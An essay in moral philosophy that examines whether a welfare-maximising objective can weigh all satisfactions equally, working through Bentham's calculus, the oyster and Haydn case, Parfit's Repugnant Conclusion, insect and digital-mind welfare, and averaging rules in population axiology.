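# Maximising welfare without ranking kinds of satisfaction

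## What a welfare objective has to specify

A welfare objective is an instruction to maximise welfare, meaning how well lives go for those who live them. Utilitarianism is the best-known moral theory centred on such an objective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, it makes maximising total well-being "the only moral requirement". Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether such an objective can treat all satisfactions alike or must rank some kinds above others.

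In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagined a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and therefore needs a function that scores possible worlds by the happiness in them. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, and defining it in other human words only postpones the problem, because the definition must end in operations on the contents of a computer's memory. Bostrom used the example to show how hard this is to code. The programmer also has to decide whose happiness to include, what counts as happiness, what makes one amount twice another, how to combine amounts from different lives, and who settles disputed cases. A human planner with a budget can leave these decisions vague.

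### What is counted, and in whom

Philosophers usually sort views of what makes a life go well into three families, following the classification in Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984).

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well. A woman who spends an evening listening to a friend play the cello is better off only by as much as she enjoys it. Preference theory holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are fulfilled. If the same woman wants her brother abroad to recover from an illness and he does, the standard version of the theory implies that she is better off even if she never hears about it, because what she wanted happened. Objective list theory holds that several goods benefit a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them; Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents*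 (2025) gives knowledge, love and friendship as examples. On this view, a man who has no friends, wants none and feels cheerful all day still lacks something that would be good for him.

The word satisfaction can stand for whatever hedonism or preference theory counts, so either a pleasure felt or a preference fulfilled.

In everyday life the theories tend to agree. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, sets out all three and adds perfectionism, which locates the good life in virtue and the excellent use of human capacities. It describes a virtuous cycle in which virtues help people reach meaningful goals, reaching them brings satisfaction, and satisfaction brings happiness. That seems roughly right for ordinary people in ordinary circumstances. It is less helpful for a powerful optimiser, which may well find the cases where the theories disagree.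 In *Varieties of Hedonism* (2002), Sobel discusses one such case, adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a person is wired to electrodes that give her the most pleasurable sensation a brain can have. If no pain offsets it and she lives a normal lifespan, a hedonist who counts only the amount of pleasure has to call this the best life for her. Sobel writes that most people find that wildly implausible. A preference theorist can disagree with the hedonist if the person wanted to do things and not merely feel them, and an objective list theorist will point to the friends and knowledge she has lost.

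The choice of what to count as welfare also affects whose welfare is counted. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers language agents, which are programs that wrap a language model in a larger system with stored memories, goals and plans. One such agent, in a simulated town, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. On a common account of desire, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By this definition the agent wanted a party, and a preference theory may have to count the party as good for the agent. Other accounts tie desire to conscious feeling, and on those the agent may want nothing. The paper does not claim to have shown conclusively that such systems have welfare, but its argument does show that a designer cannot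 choose a theory of welfare and settle separately who the beneficiaries are.

### Bentham's measure and the plain sum

Jeremy Bentham gave the classic account of how to put pleasures on a scale in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). For one person, the value of a pleasure or pain taken by itself depends on its intensity, duration, certainty, and nearness in time, which he called propinquity. Someone judging an act must add fecundity, the chance that a pleasure will lead to more pleasures or a pain to more pains, and purity, the chance that the opposite will not follow. Bentham noted that these two are strictly properties of the act, not of the feeling. When an act affects several people, a seventh factor is extent, the number of people affected.

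Bentham's procedure is to total the pleasures and pains an act seems likely to cause one person, including the later ones, and take the balance, then repeat this for each person concerned and add up the balances. He wanted people to keep the procedure in view and come as near to it as they could, but he did not expect them to go through it before every moral judgment or legislative vote. Economists took the scheme seriously as a theory of measurement. In *The theory of political economy*, Jevons began his discussion of pleasure and pain as quantities by saying that one "must undoubtedly accept" what Bentham had laid down, and copied out the first four items on Bentham's list.

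A simplified version of the procedure is the plain sum, an objective that adds equal units of satisfaction across moments and beings, whatever their source:

W = Σᵢ Σₜ s(i, t)

W is the total that the planner or machine tries to maximise. The letter i runs over every being whose welfare counts, and t over the moments of that being's life. s(i, t) is the net satisfaction that being i has at moment t, positive when pleasure outweighs pain and negative when the reverse is true. The inner Σ adds up net satisfaction over one life, and the outer Σ adds the totals for all the lives.

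Most of Bentham's list fits this formula. Intensity is the size of s, duration is the number of moments it lasts, and extent is the number of beings. Fecundity and purity are covered by the values of s at later moments. Certainty matters when the outcome is unknown, in which case the planner multiplies each possible total by its probability. Propinquity is left out, because a unit next year counts the same as a unit today. A preference theorist can also use the formula, with s as the strength of the preferences fulfilled. But a wish about something that happens after one's death has no obvious t, so it may be easier to add up preferences than moments.

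It is harder to specify the unit to maximise. Walking barefoot through grass with someone you love, winning a tense tennis match and eating a good burger are all pleasant, but Sobel doubts that they share a single sensation that a person could be told to maximise. He quotes the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who looked for a common quality in his own pleasures and found only that he regarded them all as desirable. Sobel also uses the philosopher William Alston's argument that sensations draw attention away from other things as they grow stronger, whereas the more pleasure a pianist takes in playing, the easier it is to concentrate on the piano.

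If Sidgwick was right, s measures how much somebody wants or would choose an experience, rather than some inner quantity. Its units then depend on who is judging, so a planner who uses a plain sum still needs someone to judge amounts, even without ranking any satisfactions as higher or lower.

### Push-pin and the ranking of kinds

Bentham's most famous remark on this comes from a chapter of *The Rationale of Reward* about how far governments should support the arts and sciences. He wrote that the value of the arts and sciences of amusement and curiosity is exactly in proportion to the pleasure they yield, and that any other ranking among them is "altogether fanciful". He held that, prejudice aside, push-pin is "of equal value" with music and poetry, and is worth more than either if it gives more pleasure. Push-pin was a children's game much like tiddlywinks (Hales 2007, *Mill v. Miller,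 or Higher and Lower Pleasures*). Bentham added that everybody can play it, while only a few people relish poetry.

Most readers know the remark as "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry". Those words are not Bentham's. The editor's note to the Classical Utilitarianism Web Site's *The Rationale of Reward* traces them to John Stuart Mill's essay on Bentham. Vergara (2011), in *Bentham and Mill on the “Quality” of Pleasures*, argues that the misquotation has done damage. Bentham deliberately preferred the word "value" to "quantity" and was asking what an activity is worth to society, not which pleasure an individual should cultivate. He also credited the arts with keeping idle and powerful people away from war.

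Vergara is right about the wording and the context, but these may not change Bentham's position on ranking kinds of satisfaction. The extra value of a pastime that prevents wars comes from the amount of pain it avoids.

 

In the chapter, Bentham sides with people whose amusements get sneered at. He attacks the essayist Joseph Addison for ridiculing acrostics and puppet shows, and calls critics of taste "interrupters" of other people's pleasure. A large part of the appeal of a plain sum is that nobody's enjoyment counts for less because a cultivated person looks down on it.

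A hypothetical town can pay for only one evening's entertainment. A thousand people would enjoy an hour of push-pin at 2 units each, for a total of 2,000. A hundred would enjoy an hour of poetry at 10 units each, for a total of 1,000. A planner who maximises the plain sum would choose push-pin. If the poetry lovers got 30 units each, their total would be 3,000 and the planner would choose poetry. In both cases the planner assumes that an hour of poetry gives each listener more pleasure than an hour of push-pin gives each player, without ranking the kinds of pleasure.

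An objective ranks kinds of satisfaction if it values one kind more than another when the amounts are equal. The planner could do this with a weight, such as multiplying every unit of poetic pleasure by three; with a ceiling, such as counting at most 500 units from push-pin however many people played; or with absolute priority, such as considering push-pin only when two plans are tied on poetry.

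Several claims that sound like rankings pass this test. Hauskeller (2011), in *No Philosophy for Swine*, points out that a hedonist can accept that the pleasure of eating when hungry feels different from that of reading a good book without holding that either is better. Saying that reading is cheaper and safer than drinking, and that its pleasure lasts longer, doesn't rank kinds either. Earlier utilitarians mostly defended the pleasures of the mind in this way.

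The test requires a measure of amount that is separate from the judgment of worth. Vergara notes that if "intensity" covers everything that makes a feeling pleasant apart from its duration, then it is true by definition that only intensity and duration matter. Someone who thinks poetry is better in kind could then record that belief by giving poetry a higher intensity, and the formula would still look neutral.

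### Where the pig objection came from

The complaint that such a theory suits pigs is much older than Bentham. The Greek philosopher Epicurus made pleasure the goal of life, and Mill reports in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (reprinted as *A Pig, a Fool, and Socrates*) that critics likened his followers to swine "at a very early period".

Thomas Carlyle, the Scottish essayist, wrote the most elaborate version in 1850. His pamphlet *Jesuitism* includes "Pig Philosophy", a mock treatise attributed to a furious German named Sauerteig, which sets out the beliefs pigs would record if they could write. They believe that the universe is an immeasurable trough, and that moral good is being able to get at the pig's-wash and moral evil is not being able to. The whole duty of pigs is to "diminish the quantity of unattainable and increase that of attainable". Justice matters to them because quarrels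 spill the general stock, though pig science has no way to determine what any one pig's share should be.

Carlyle names no philosopher in these propositions, and much of the pamphlet is about the insincerity of English religion. But the satire applies to preference theories of welfare as well as to hedonism, because his pigs define paradise as "perfect fulfilment of one's wishes", so that a pig could imagine nothing beyond what it had.

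Mill reported that German, French and English opponents of hedonism compared its defenders to pigs. He repeated the Epicureans' reply that it is the accusers who insult people, since they assume that people can enjoy only what pigs enjoy. He also argued that some pleasures are better in kind, as shown by the preferences of people who know both kinds.

Hauskeller thinks the Epicureans are right to reply that human beings need more than food and sex to be happy, so a hedonist has no reason to provide them with only those. But the critics wanted the stronger claim that a human life is better than a pig's, not merely different. A planner looking after a fixed population of people might never have to decide whether this is true, but one who can also choose which beings will exist has to. Mill himself granted that a being with low capacities for enjoyment has the best chance of having them fully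 satisfied.

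## Why a plain sum of satisfaction favours the simplest beings

Suppose a planner can decide which beings will exist and has 1,000 units of some resource, such as land, food or electricity, to support them. A human life uses 100 units of the resource and yields 50 units of satisfaction in total. A simple being, which might be a small animal or a small program capable of feeling, uses 1 unit of the resource and yields 1 unit of satisfaction.

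| Plan | Humans | Simple beings | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on humans | 10 | 0 | 500 |
| Half the budget on each | 5 | 500 | 750 |
| Everything on simple beings | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each human gets fifty times as much satisfaction as a simple being but uses a hundred times as much of the budget. If the planner gives up one human, total satisfaction falls by 50. The 100 units of budget this frees can support 100 simple beings, who add 100 to the total. Each further replacement brings the same net gain of 50, so the planner continues until no humans are left.

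Let nₖ be the number of beings of kind k, uₖ the satisfaction each one yields, cₖ the resources each one needs and R the total resources available. The planner maximises total satisfaction, Σₖ nₖuₖ, while keeping total resource use, Σₖ nₖcₖ, at or below R. Both sums are linear, so the best plan devotes all the resources to the kind with the highest ratio of uₖ to cₖ. A mixture does equally well only if two or more kinds tie for the highest ratio.

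The planner can reach this result without a low opinion of human life or a high opinion of simple pleasures. The result would reverse if a human life required 40 units, because the budget would then support 25 humans with a total satisfaction of 1,250, and the planner would create no simple beings. The argument also assumes that the beings don't need one another. If every 400 simple beings needed a human keeper, the best plan would be 800 simple beings and two humans, created mainly as keepers, for a total of 900.

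Whether small minds produce more welfare from the same resources is an empirical question. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine minds ranging from insect-like ones to one with more computing power than the whole human population. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use along this range, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the greatest total. If it grows faster, a few giant minds do. Human-sized minds would be best only if the relationship happened to have a threshold or a kink near the human level, which they think would be a somewhat suspicious coincidence. In the example above, a hundredfold increase in resources raises satisfaction only fiftyfold, so small minds produce the greater total.

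The giant minds are known as "utility monsters", a term from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) for beings who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Nozick objected that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone else to them. A vast crowd of simple beings poses the same problem for a plain sum as a single monster does, because in both cases humans turn resources into satisfaction too inefficiently to keep their share.

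### One life: Haydn and the oyster

The same arithmetic applies within a single life, with years in place of money. The best-known example comes from Roger Crisp's 1997 guidebook to Mill, and BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reprints the passage. An angel offers a soul in heaven that is waiting for a life on Earth a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, enjoy success, travel, and be cheerful and popular. The oyster will feel only a mild sensual pleasure, like that of a person floating very drunk in a warm bath. The soul asks for Haydn. The angel then offers to let the oyster live as long as the soul likes, whereas Haydn will die at 77.

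A soul that chooses between Haydn's life and an oyster's by total pleasure alone must choose the oyster's if it is long enough. If each year of Haydn's 77-year life contains 1,000 units of pleasure and each year of the oyster's contains 1, the totals are equal when the oyster has lived 77,000 years. Making Haydn's life a million times more pleasant only raises that figure to 77 billion years.

J. M. E. McTaggart, a British idealist philosopher, had made the comparison seventy years earlier and accepted the result. According to Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, McTaggart compared a million years of a rich human life with an "oyster-like" life that has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He held that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and a million times better if it went on longer still.

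Kraut rejects this and looks for the step at which McTaggart went wrong. One possibility is that an oyster's good now and its good later never add up to more good for the oyster. It may want to eat now, but it has no desire to eat tomorrow, because it has no idea of itself as something that lasts. This might persuade the soul in Crisp's story, which wants to know how good a life will be for the one who lives it, but it doesn't help a planner who uses the plain sum. The planner adds up moments whoever they belong to, whether or not the oyster cares about the total.

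Kraut also considers whether the oyster's pleasure might eventually stop being good for it, or add less and less each year and so never pass some limit. Either change would replace the plain sum with another way of adding. Kraut himself argues that goods come in different orders, so enough of the best human goods is better than any amount of the oyster's pleasure. He says that a student who writes many C papers is still a worse student than one who writes fewer A papers. This view ranks kinds of satisfaction, and Kraut doesn't think he needs to explain why the ranking holds. He has experienced both mildly pleasant tastes and some of the great goods of human life, and he thinks this makes the judgment self-evident.

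*Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, a blog post, defends choosing the oyster with an argument that doesn't begin from a sum. It gives Haydn 100,000 units of welfare a day and the oyster a tenth of a unit. The argument has three steps:

- Improve each of Haydn's 77 years slightly, to 100,010 units a day, and then add an enormous number of further days, each of them very slightly good. This longer life should be better than Haydn's actual one, since every day in it is better than before and the extra days are good too.
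- Compare the longer life with the oyster's. With enough of those nearly empty days, its average per day falls to less than a millionth of the oyster's. The oyster's life then has a far higher average, a far higher total and a more even spread, so it should be better than the longer life.
- If the oyster's life is better than the longer life, and the longer life is better than Haydn's, the oyster's life is better than Haydn's.

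A reader replied under the post that the argument shows only that four plausible claims can't all be true, the fourth being that it is better to be Haydn. The reader would give up the one they find least plausible, the middle step, which says that a much higher average, a much higher total and a more even spread of welfare make a life better. They add that self-awareness disappears somewhere between Haydn and the oyster, so the lives differ in more than their amounts of welfare. This reply is good, but a hedonist can't use it. If pleasure is the only thing that makes a life go well, self-awareness matters only for the pleasure it brings, and the middle step is very hard to deny.

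Crisp didn't think his story refuted hedonism. In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2006) asks philosophers to take the theory more seriously and blames its decline largely on two objections: the charge that it is a philosophy for swine, and Nozick's experience machine.

### Many people with muzak and potatoes

Parfit's version of the problem, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), concerns human populations. He compares a population A with B, which has twice as many people, all worse off than the people in A but more than half as well off. B contains more happiness in total, just as two bottles more than half full hold more than one full bottle, so B is better by a plain sum. By the same reasoning, C is better than B, D is better than C, and so on to Z, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Nobody in Z suffers, but all they have is "muzak and potatoes".

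Anyone who thinks that a greater total of happiness is always better, other things being equal, has to accept that for any ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there must be some much larger population whose existence would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In the same essay he poses a similar choice within one life, between a Century of Ecstasy and an eternity of drab contentment.

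Parfit thought Z was a much stronger objection to the total view than the utility monster. For the monster to deserve everyone's resources, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's, and nobody can imagine such a life even dimly. Z is also a utility monster, but its size comes from the number of lives, and people can imagine a drab life and then imagine very many of them.

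Giving up the adding may not be enough to avoid this conclusion, because the conclusion also follows from principles that don't mention totals. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) adapts an argument of Parfit's to show this with three worlds.

| World | Who lives there | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at level 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 101, plus 99 million at 1 | 200 million |
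| Z | The same 100 million people, all at level 3 | 300 million |

A+ seems better than A because everyone in A gains a little and the new people have lives they would rather have than not. Z seems better than A+ because the same people have more satisfaction, both in total and on average, and it is shared more equally. If both judgements are right and "better than" is transitive, then Z is better than A.

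Opponents usually dispute the move from A to A+. But anyone who rejects it has to say that A+ is no improvement on A, although everyone in A+ has reason to be glad of the change. Huemer concludes that most people should revise their intuition about Z. Parfit, who had an earlier version of the argument, called it a paradox and kept looking for a way to avoid its conclusion.

### Ants, and how much they can feel

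The people in Z are human, so each can't need much less to live on than a person in a poor country today. Other animals need far less. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) extends Parfit's argument to them, assuming a hedonist utilitarianism that maximises total pleasure.

Sebo begins with one million people who have a million units of pleasure each, a total of a trillion. Two million people with 999,999 units each would have almost twice as much in total, and many readers will find that better. Four million with 999,998 each would have almost twice as much again. If the population keeps doubling while each person's pleasure falls by one unit, the total never falls, and everyone eventually has a single unit. The final population would be a number with more than 300,000 digits, too large for any universe to hold. The numbers are much smaller with ants. If an ant's life contained one unit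 on Sebo's scale, slightly more than a trillion ants would have more pleasure in total than the original million people.

Sebo uses the term "rebugnant conclusion" for the claim that a planner who had to choose between humans and ants should bring about the ants if they would experience more pleasure in total, all else being equal.

Research on welfare ranges aims to estimate how large a unit an ant deserves. An animal's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst it can feel at a given moment. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers collect indirect evidence, such as the size and wiring of the brain or how the animal's behaviour seems to depend on pain and reward. They convert this evidence into a fraction of the human range and usually multiply it by the probability that the animal feels anything at all. The animal's lifetime capacity also depends on how long it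 lives.

Each of these steps is uncertain. Sebo assumes that animals with bigger brains and longer lives tend to have more capacity for welfare, but he doubts that this capacity is a simple function of neuron counts or lifespans. Behaviour is also hard to interpret. Hermit crabs weigh the strength of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to abandon, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch treats this kind of evaluation as evidence of feeling. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, point out that a chess program also weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have produced pains that are more intense, second for second, than any pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating brings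 a comparable gain.

Better measurements would help a great deal with practical choices between, say, chickens and fish, but they are less likely to keep humans from being outweighed by more numerous beings. If a human's capacity for pleasure and pain is r times an insect's, insects outweigh humanity whenever there are more than r of them for every human, for any finite r. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong work through a case in which the concern owed to a being is proportional to this capacity, and an insect has at least one-millionth of the human capacity. At a millionth each, the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects count for as much as 10¹³ humans, over a thousand times the number now alive. For all insects together to count only as much as all humans, an insect's capacity would have to be less than a billionth of a human's.

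Counting neurons gives a similar answer. Sebo quotes a rough estimate of between 10²³ and 10²⁴ neurons on Earth, mostly in small land arthropods, fish and nematodes. Eight billion humans, with some 86 billion neurons each, have about 7 × 10²⁰ in total, less than one percent of even the lower figure.

These comparisons concern how much welfare is at stake, and that welfare may be negative. If most insects have bad lives, a planner maximising the plain sum would try to relieve their suffering or have fewer of them, but their interests would still dominate the total. Simple beings can dominate the expected total even if they are very unlikely to feel anything. Sebo describes a case called "Pascal's bugging", in which microbes are almost certainly not sentient and would feel almost nothing if they were, yet are so numerous that their expected welfare exceeds everyone else's. He takes nematodes,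 with about 300 neurons each, as a plausible real example.

### Machines built for pleasure

Evolution didn't design ants or humans to be happy, but an engineer could try to design a being that is. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They prefer it to "utility monster" partly because they find that term insulting to beings who may simply have very good lives. They describe several ways a digital mind (a conscious mind running on a computer) could become a super-beneficiary.

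Hunger limits how much humans enjoy food, libido limits how much they enjoy sex, and boredom and tolerance dull any repeated pleasure. A designer could loosen these limits and remove much of the pain, so that a digital mind spent far more of its time in the states that humans find most pleasant. Shulman and Bostrom call this hedonic skew. More speculatively, a designer could extend the hedonic range, giving a mind states of bliss that no human brain can produce, perhaps as rewarding as the worst torture is painful.

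Others affect the price. Computer hardware can run a mind faster, so that thousands of years of experience might fit into one calendar year, and a digital mind needs no housing, transport or medicine. Suppose, as Shulman and Bostrom do at one point, that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of life in place of one, before anyone has made the minds any happier. (They also discuss minds with wishes that are trivially easy to fulfil, which matter to preference theory.)

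Some moral views imply no duty to create such beings, but still have implications for how they should be treated once they exist. Shulman and Bostrom say that a simple utilitarian view then implies transferring all resources to the super-beneficiaries and letting humanity perish if it is no longer useful to them. Weaker principles also cause problems. A state that paid a universal basic income according to how much each recipient would benefit might buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

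A designer who maximised the plain sum of satisfaction would remove everything that used resources without adding pleasure. *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) takes an example from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, in which a scientist breeds a gnat called the yayfly. To make room for pleasure, the scientist has removed the adults' mouths and their ability to avoid predators. They lay their eggs, fly in intense joy for a few hours, then die. Later in the novel, a character suggests running a model of a yayfly on a computer instead and turning up the pleasure. Schwitzgebel calls the product hedonium, a word for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as it can. Hedonium needs no memory, friends or point of view beyond what the pleasure itself requires.

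Schwitzgebel also does the sum for yayflies in a way that takes cost and doubt into account. He assumes that:

- there is one chance in a thousand that yayflies feel anything;
- if they do, each one gets a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime;
- a hundred million of them can hatch every day for what it costs to sustain one human for a day;
- a human lives for 100,000 days, a deliberately generous figure.

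Over that time the insectarium produces 10¹³ yayflies. Multiplying by a millionth and then by a thousandth gives an expected 10,000 human lifetimes of pleasure, compared with one for the human. Schwitzgebel's post gives a thousand, but his factors multiply to ten thousand. He invites readers who dislike this result to consider that classical utilitarianism may be mistaken.

### Whether people can judge such cases

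Perhaps readers dislike these results only because they can't take in the numbers. The philosopher John Broome wrote in 2004 that nobody has an intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people, and that philosophers shouldn't expect their intuitions about such cases to be true. Huemer agrees and adds other sources of error. When people compare A with Z, they may be imagining which world they would prefer to live in, which ignores how many people each world contains. In a passage quoted in the blog post on the eternal oyster, he also observes that people badly misjudge how small amounts build up. Most people would guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be less than a hundred feet thick if it could be folded in half fifty times, but it would be about 18 million miles thick.

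Pummer (2013) offers a reply in *Intuitions about large number cases*. Many people believe that two years of excruciating torture for one person is worse than any number of minute-long hangnail pains, each felt by a different person. Pummer grants that nobody can imagine billions of years' worth of hangnail pains. But people can imagine 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 years' worth, and the torture still seems clearly worse each time. He argues that if they would change their minds at some number, their confidence should begin to fall as the number grows. Many people's confidence stays the same, so they have reason to think that they would still judge the torture worse if they could imagine any number of hangnail pains.

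The argument is weakest in claiming that confidence should fall. If the true break-even point were a billion years of hangnails, 128 years would be almost as far from it as 4, and even a firm believer in adding up pains would feel equally sure at both. Pummer thinks people can also imagine tens of thousands of sufferers, since football fans have some sense of a full stadium, but that would still fall far short of such a break-even point. He also says that his argument gives a reason only to people who share the intuition. Mogensen (2022) also examines the evidence from psychology, including people's weak response to increases in the number of lives at stake, and finds the case for distrusting these intuitions unconvincing.

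Doubts about our intuitions about large numbers would remove one piece of evidence against the plain sum, but they wouldn't prove it right. The decision would then rest on general principles such as Huemer's, which people find plausible largely because of how they work in small cases. The budget example uses only small numbers, so a failure to imagine large numbers can't explain why someone objects to replacing ten humans with a thousand contented simple beings.

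### The cost of a life worth living

In a footnote to his essay that bears directly on the budget argument, Parfit notes that each person needs a great many resources just to reach the level at which life begins to be worth living, and that these resources add nothing to total happiness. Economists often assume that resources do more good for people who are badly off, which seems to imply that a planner would get the most happiness by spreading resources among people whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit calls it an obvious oversight to draw this conclusion without counting the resources needed to reach that level.

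A numerical example shows how much the resources needed to reach zero matter. Suppose that the first 50 units of resource bring a human life up to zero, the next 10 add 20 units of satisfaction, and a further 40 add 30 more. A good life then takes 100 units and yields 50, as in the original example, while a drab one takes 60 and yields 20. With 1,000 units, the planner can support ten good lives for a total of 500 or sixteen drab ones for 320, and chooses the good lives. If reaching zero took no resources, the same 1,000 units would support twenty good lives for a total of 1,000 or a hundred drab ones for 2,000, and the planner would choose the drab lives.

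Z, a vast population of people living on muzak and potatoes, can't be produced in practice. This is a good reply to anyone who fears that a plain sum would lead a government to aim for it, but Parfit didn't think it saved the total view as a moral principle. He wrote that the impossibility was merely technical, and that a principle that ranks Z above A is open to objection whether or not anyone could bring Z about.

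The reply also depends on the beings having human needs. It may still work for wild insects, because most species lay huge numbers of eggs and most of the young die soon after hatching, which makes it hard to ensure that their lives are good on balance. It doesn't work for yayflies or digital minds, since their designers would have removed the hunger, disease and early suffering that make the first 50 units necessary. A super-beneficiary's maker would try to reduce the resources needed to get from nothing to a life worth living, and a simpler being may need fewer of them.

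### Accepting the result

Sebo advises utilitarians to accept the rebugnant conclusion in theory. He argues that every moral theory has some implications that seem implausible, and that people should expect to dislike this one even if it is true, because they are self-interested, biased in favour of their own species and insensitive to scale. He adds that any population looks normal from its own point of view. A world of humans would look like Parfit's Z to a few enormous minds and like a collection of utility monsters to a swarm of tiny ones.

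In practice, Sebo expects the theory to require much less for now. People know little about how to give insects good lives, and if humanity survives, it may eventually be able to create far more happy beings than it could by sacrificing itself today. But these reasons are temporary, and Sebo thinks the best future population will probably be either a much larger number of much smaller beings or a much smaller number of much larger ones, rather than many more beings like us.

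Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong questioned this combination of radical theory and mild advice in a review essay, which they circulated in draft in August 2025 and published in *Ethics* in April 2026. They discuss Sebo's later book *The Moral Circle*, Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* and a book by the anthropologist Webb Keane. They argue that all three books bring readers close to the conclusion that human interests should have drastically lower priority, but stop short of it.

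Sebo recommends making some sacrifices for other beings while "still meeting our own needs". The reviewers ask why his principles should guarantee that humans can meet their needs if the total interests of fish and insects are so much greater. They also note that the book never says whether to save a human stranger or ten million ants from a runaway trolley.

Birch, who doesn't rely on a utilitarian sum, wants panels of ordinary citizens to judge which precautions on behalf of possibly sentient beings are proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that such panels will almost certainly favour humans. Suppose a panel instead gave each species seats according to its numbers, its probability of being sentient and its degree of sentience. Even if insects had only a one-in-ten chance of feeling anything, and a millionth of the human capacity if they did, they would have about a hundred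 representatives for every representative of humans. That panel might consider razing London to prevent the deaths of the insects and other animals that die there each year, which no ordinary panel would consider.

They don't think giving up utilitarianism removes the difficulty. Many philosophers who reject it hold that any being able to deliberate consciously at a human level or above deserves at least the same rights as humans, and future AI systems might meet that standard in great numbers. *Ethics for a tragic world* (O'Brien, 2026) also describes an "insect challenge" for theories of rights: if sentience is enough to give an animal a robust right not to be harmed, and insects are sentient, then much of what people do every day is seriously wrong.

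The reviewers agree that certain familiar principles imply a radical demotion of humanity, but disagree about what to conclude. One is tempted to accept that humans don't deserve the priority they usually get. The other would rather replace or qualify any principle with that implication. Schwitzgebel (2025) announced the draft in a blog post, *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*. When a reader of the post brought up conservatism, Schwitzgebel replied that there is a case for a principled form of it that errs on the side of not spoiling things that are already good.

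## Changing how satisfaction is added, without ranking its kinds

A planner who wants to keep some humans in the budget example, without claiming that human satisfactions are better in kind, can still treat all units of satisfaction alike but change how they are added. Philosophers have studied this for decades in population axiology, the study of how to rank outcomes that differ in how many people ever live or in who they are. In *Population axiology*, Greaves surveys the main proposals and finds a serious objection to each.

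### Averaging

The most obvious change is to divide the total by the number of beings:

A = (Σᵢ uᵢ) / n

Here uᵢ is the satisfaction in being i's whole life, and n is the number of beings who ever live. In the budget example, ten humans average 50 units and a thousand simple beings average 1, so the planner spends the budget on humans. A mixture of five humans and 500 simple beings averages only about 1.5. But a single human also averages 50, so the planner has no reason to support ten humans rather than one. Averaging also doesn't protect humans from super-beneficiaries, whose lives would raise the average.

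Averaging over lives doesn't solve the oyster problem, because each life's score is still the sum of its moments. If the planner averaged over moments as well, Haydn's life at 1,000 units a year would score higher than the oyster's at 1 unit a year, however long the oyster lived. But a life of one year at 1,001 units would then score higher than Haydn's 77 years, and a yayfly's few hours of intense joy might score higher still.

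Parfit noticed a similar fault in some writers' versions, which average only over the lives in progress at a given time. On these versions, the deaths of everyone but the best-off would have improved things. Averaging over whole lives avoids this absurdity, since dying early makes a life worth living go worse. But it could still imply that only the people of the best-off nation, the Norwegians in Parfit's example, should have children.

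The best-known objection to averaging is the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are worse than nothing than to add people whose lives are worth living. If the ten humans are each at 50, adding one human whose life is pure misery, at −50, lowers the average to about 41. Adding ten contented simple beings, at 1 each, lowers it to 25.5. Under averaging, the planner should therefore create the miserable human instead of the simple beings, who would have pleasant lives and harm nobody.

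One reply is to rely on averages only when populations are large. Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng proposed variable-value rules, which multiply the average by a function g(n) that rises almost in proportion to n at first and then levels off. If g never exceeds some limit G, a crowd of simple beings at 1 unit each is never worth more than G, while ten humans at 50 units each are worth 50 × g(10). The planner then keeps the humans, however large the crowd, if g(10) is more than a fiftieth of G. But for large populations the rule is close to plain averaging, so it again leads to the Sadistic Conclusion.

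Ted Sider showed in 1991 that a rule can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without ever penalising the addition of a good life. The rule orders everyone with positive satisfaction from best-off to worst-off. It counts the first person's satisfaction in full, divides the second's by r, the third's by r², and so on, with r slightly above 1. If r is 1.01, ten humans with 50 units each score about 478, while even an endless line of simple beings with 1 unit each scores no more than 101. But the rule gives the most weight to those who are already best off. If Jim has 100 units and Bob has 20, moving 40 from Jim to Bob makes the outcome worse, even if both end up with slightly more than 60. Sider offered the rule only to show what was possible.

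Averaging also becomes close to a kind of adding when the world already contains many beings. Suppose N beings exist whatever the planner does, with an average of a. Adding n beings with u units each changes the overall average by n(u − a)/(N + n), which is close to n(u − a)/N when N is much larger than n. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that with a large enough background population, averaging agrees with a rule that adds up how far each life exceeds a. Their background population can include past people, animals and distant aliens.

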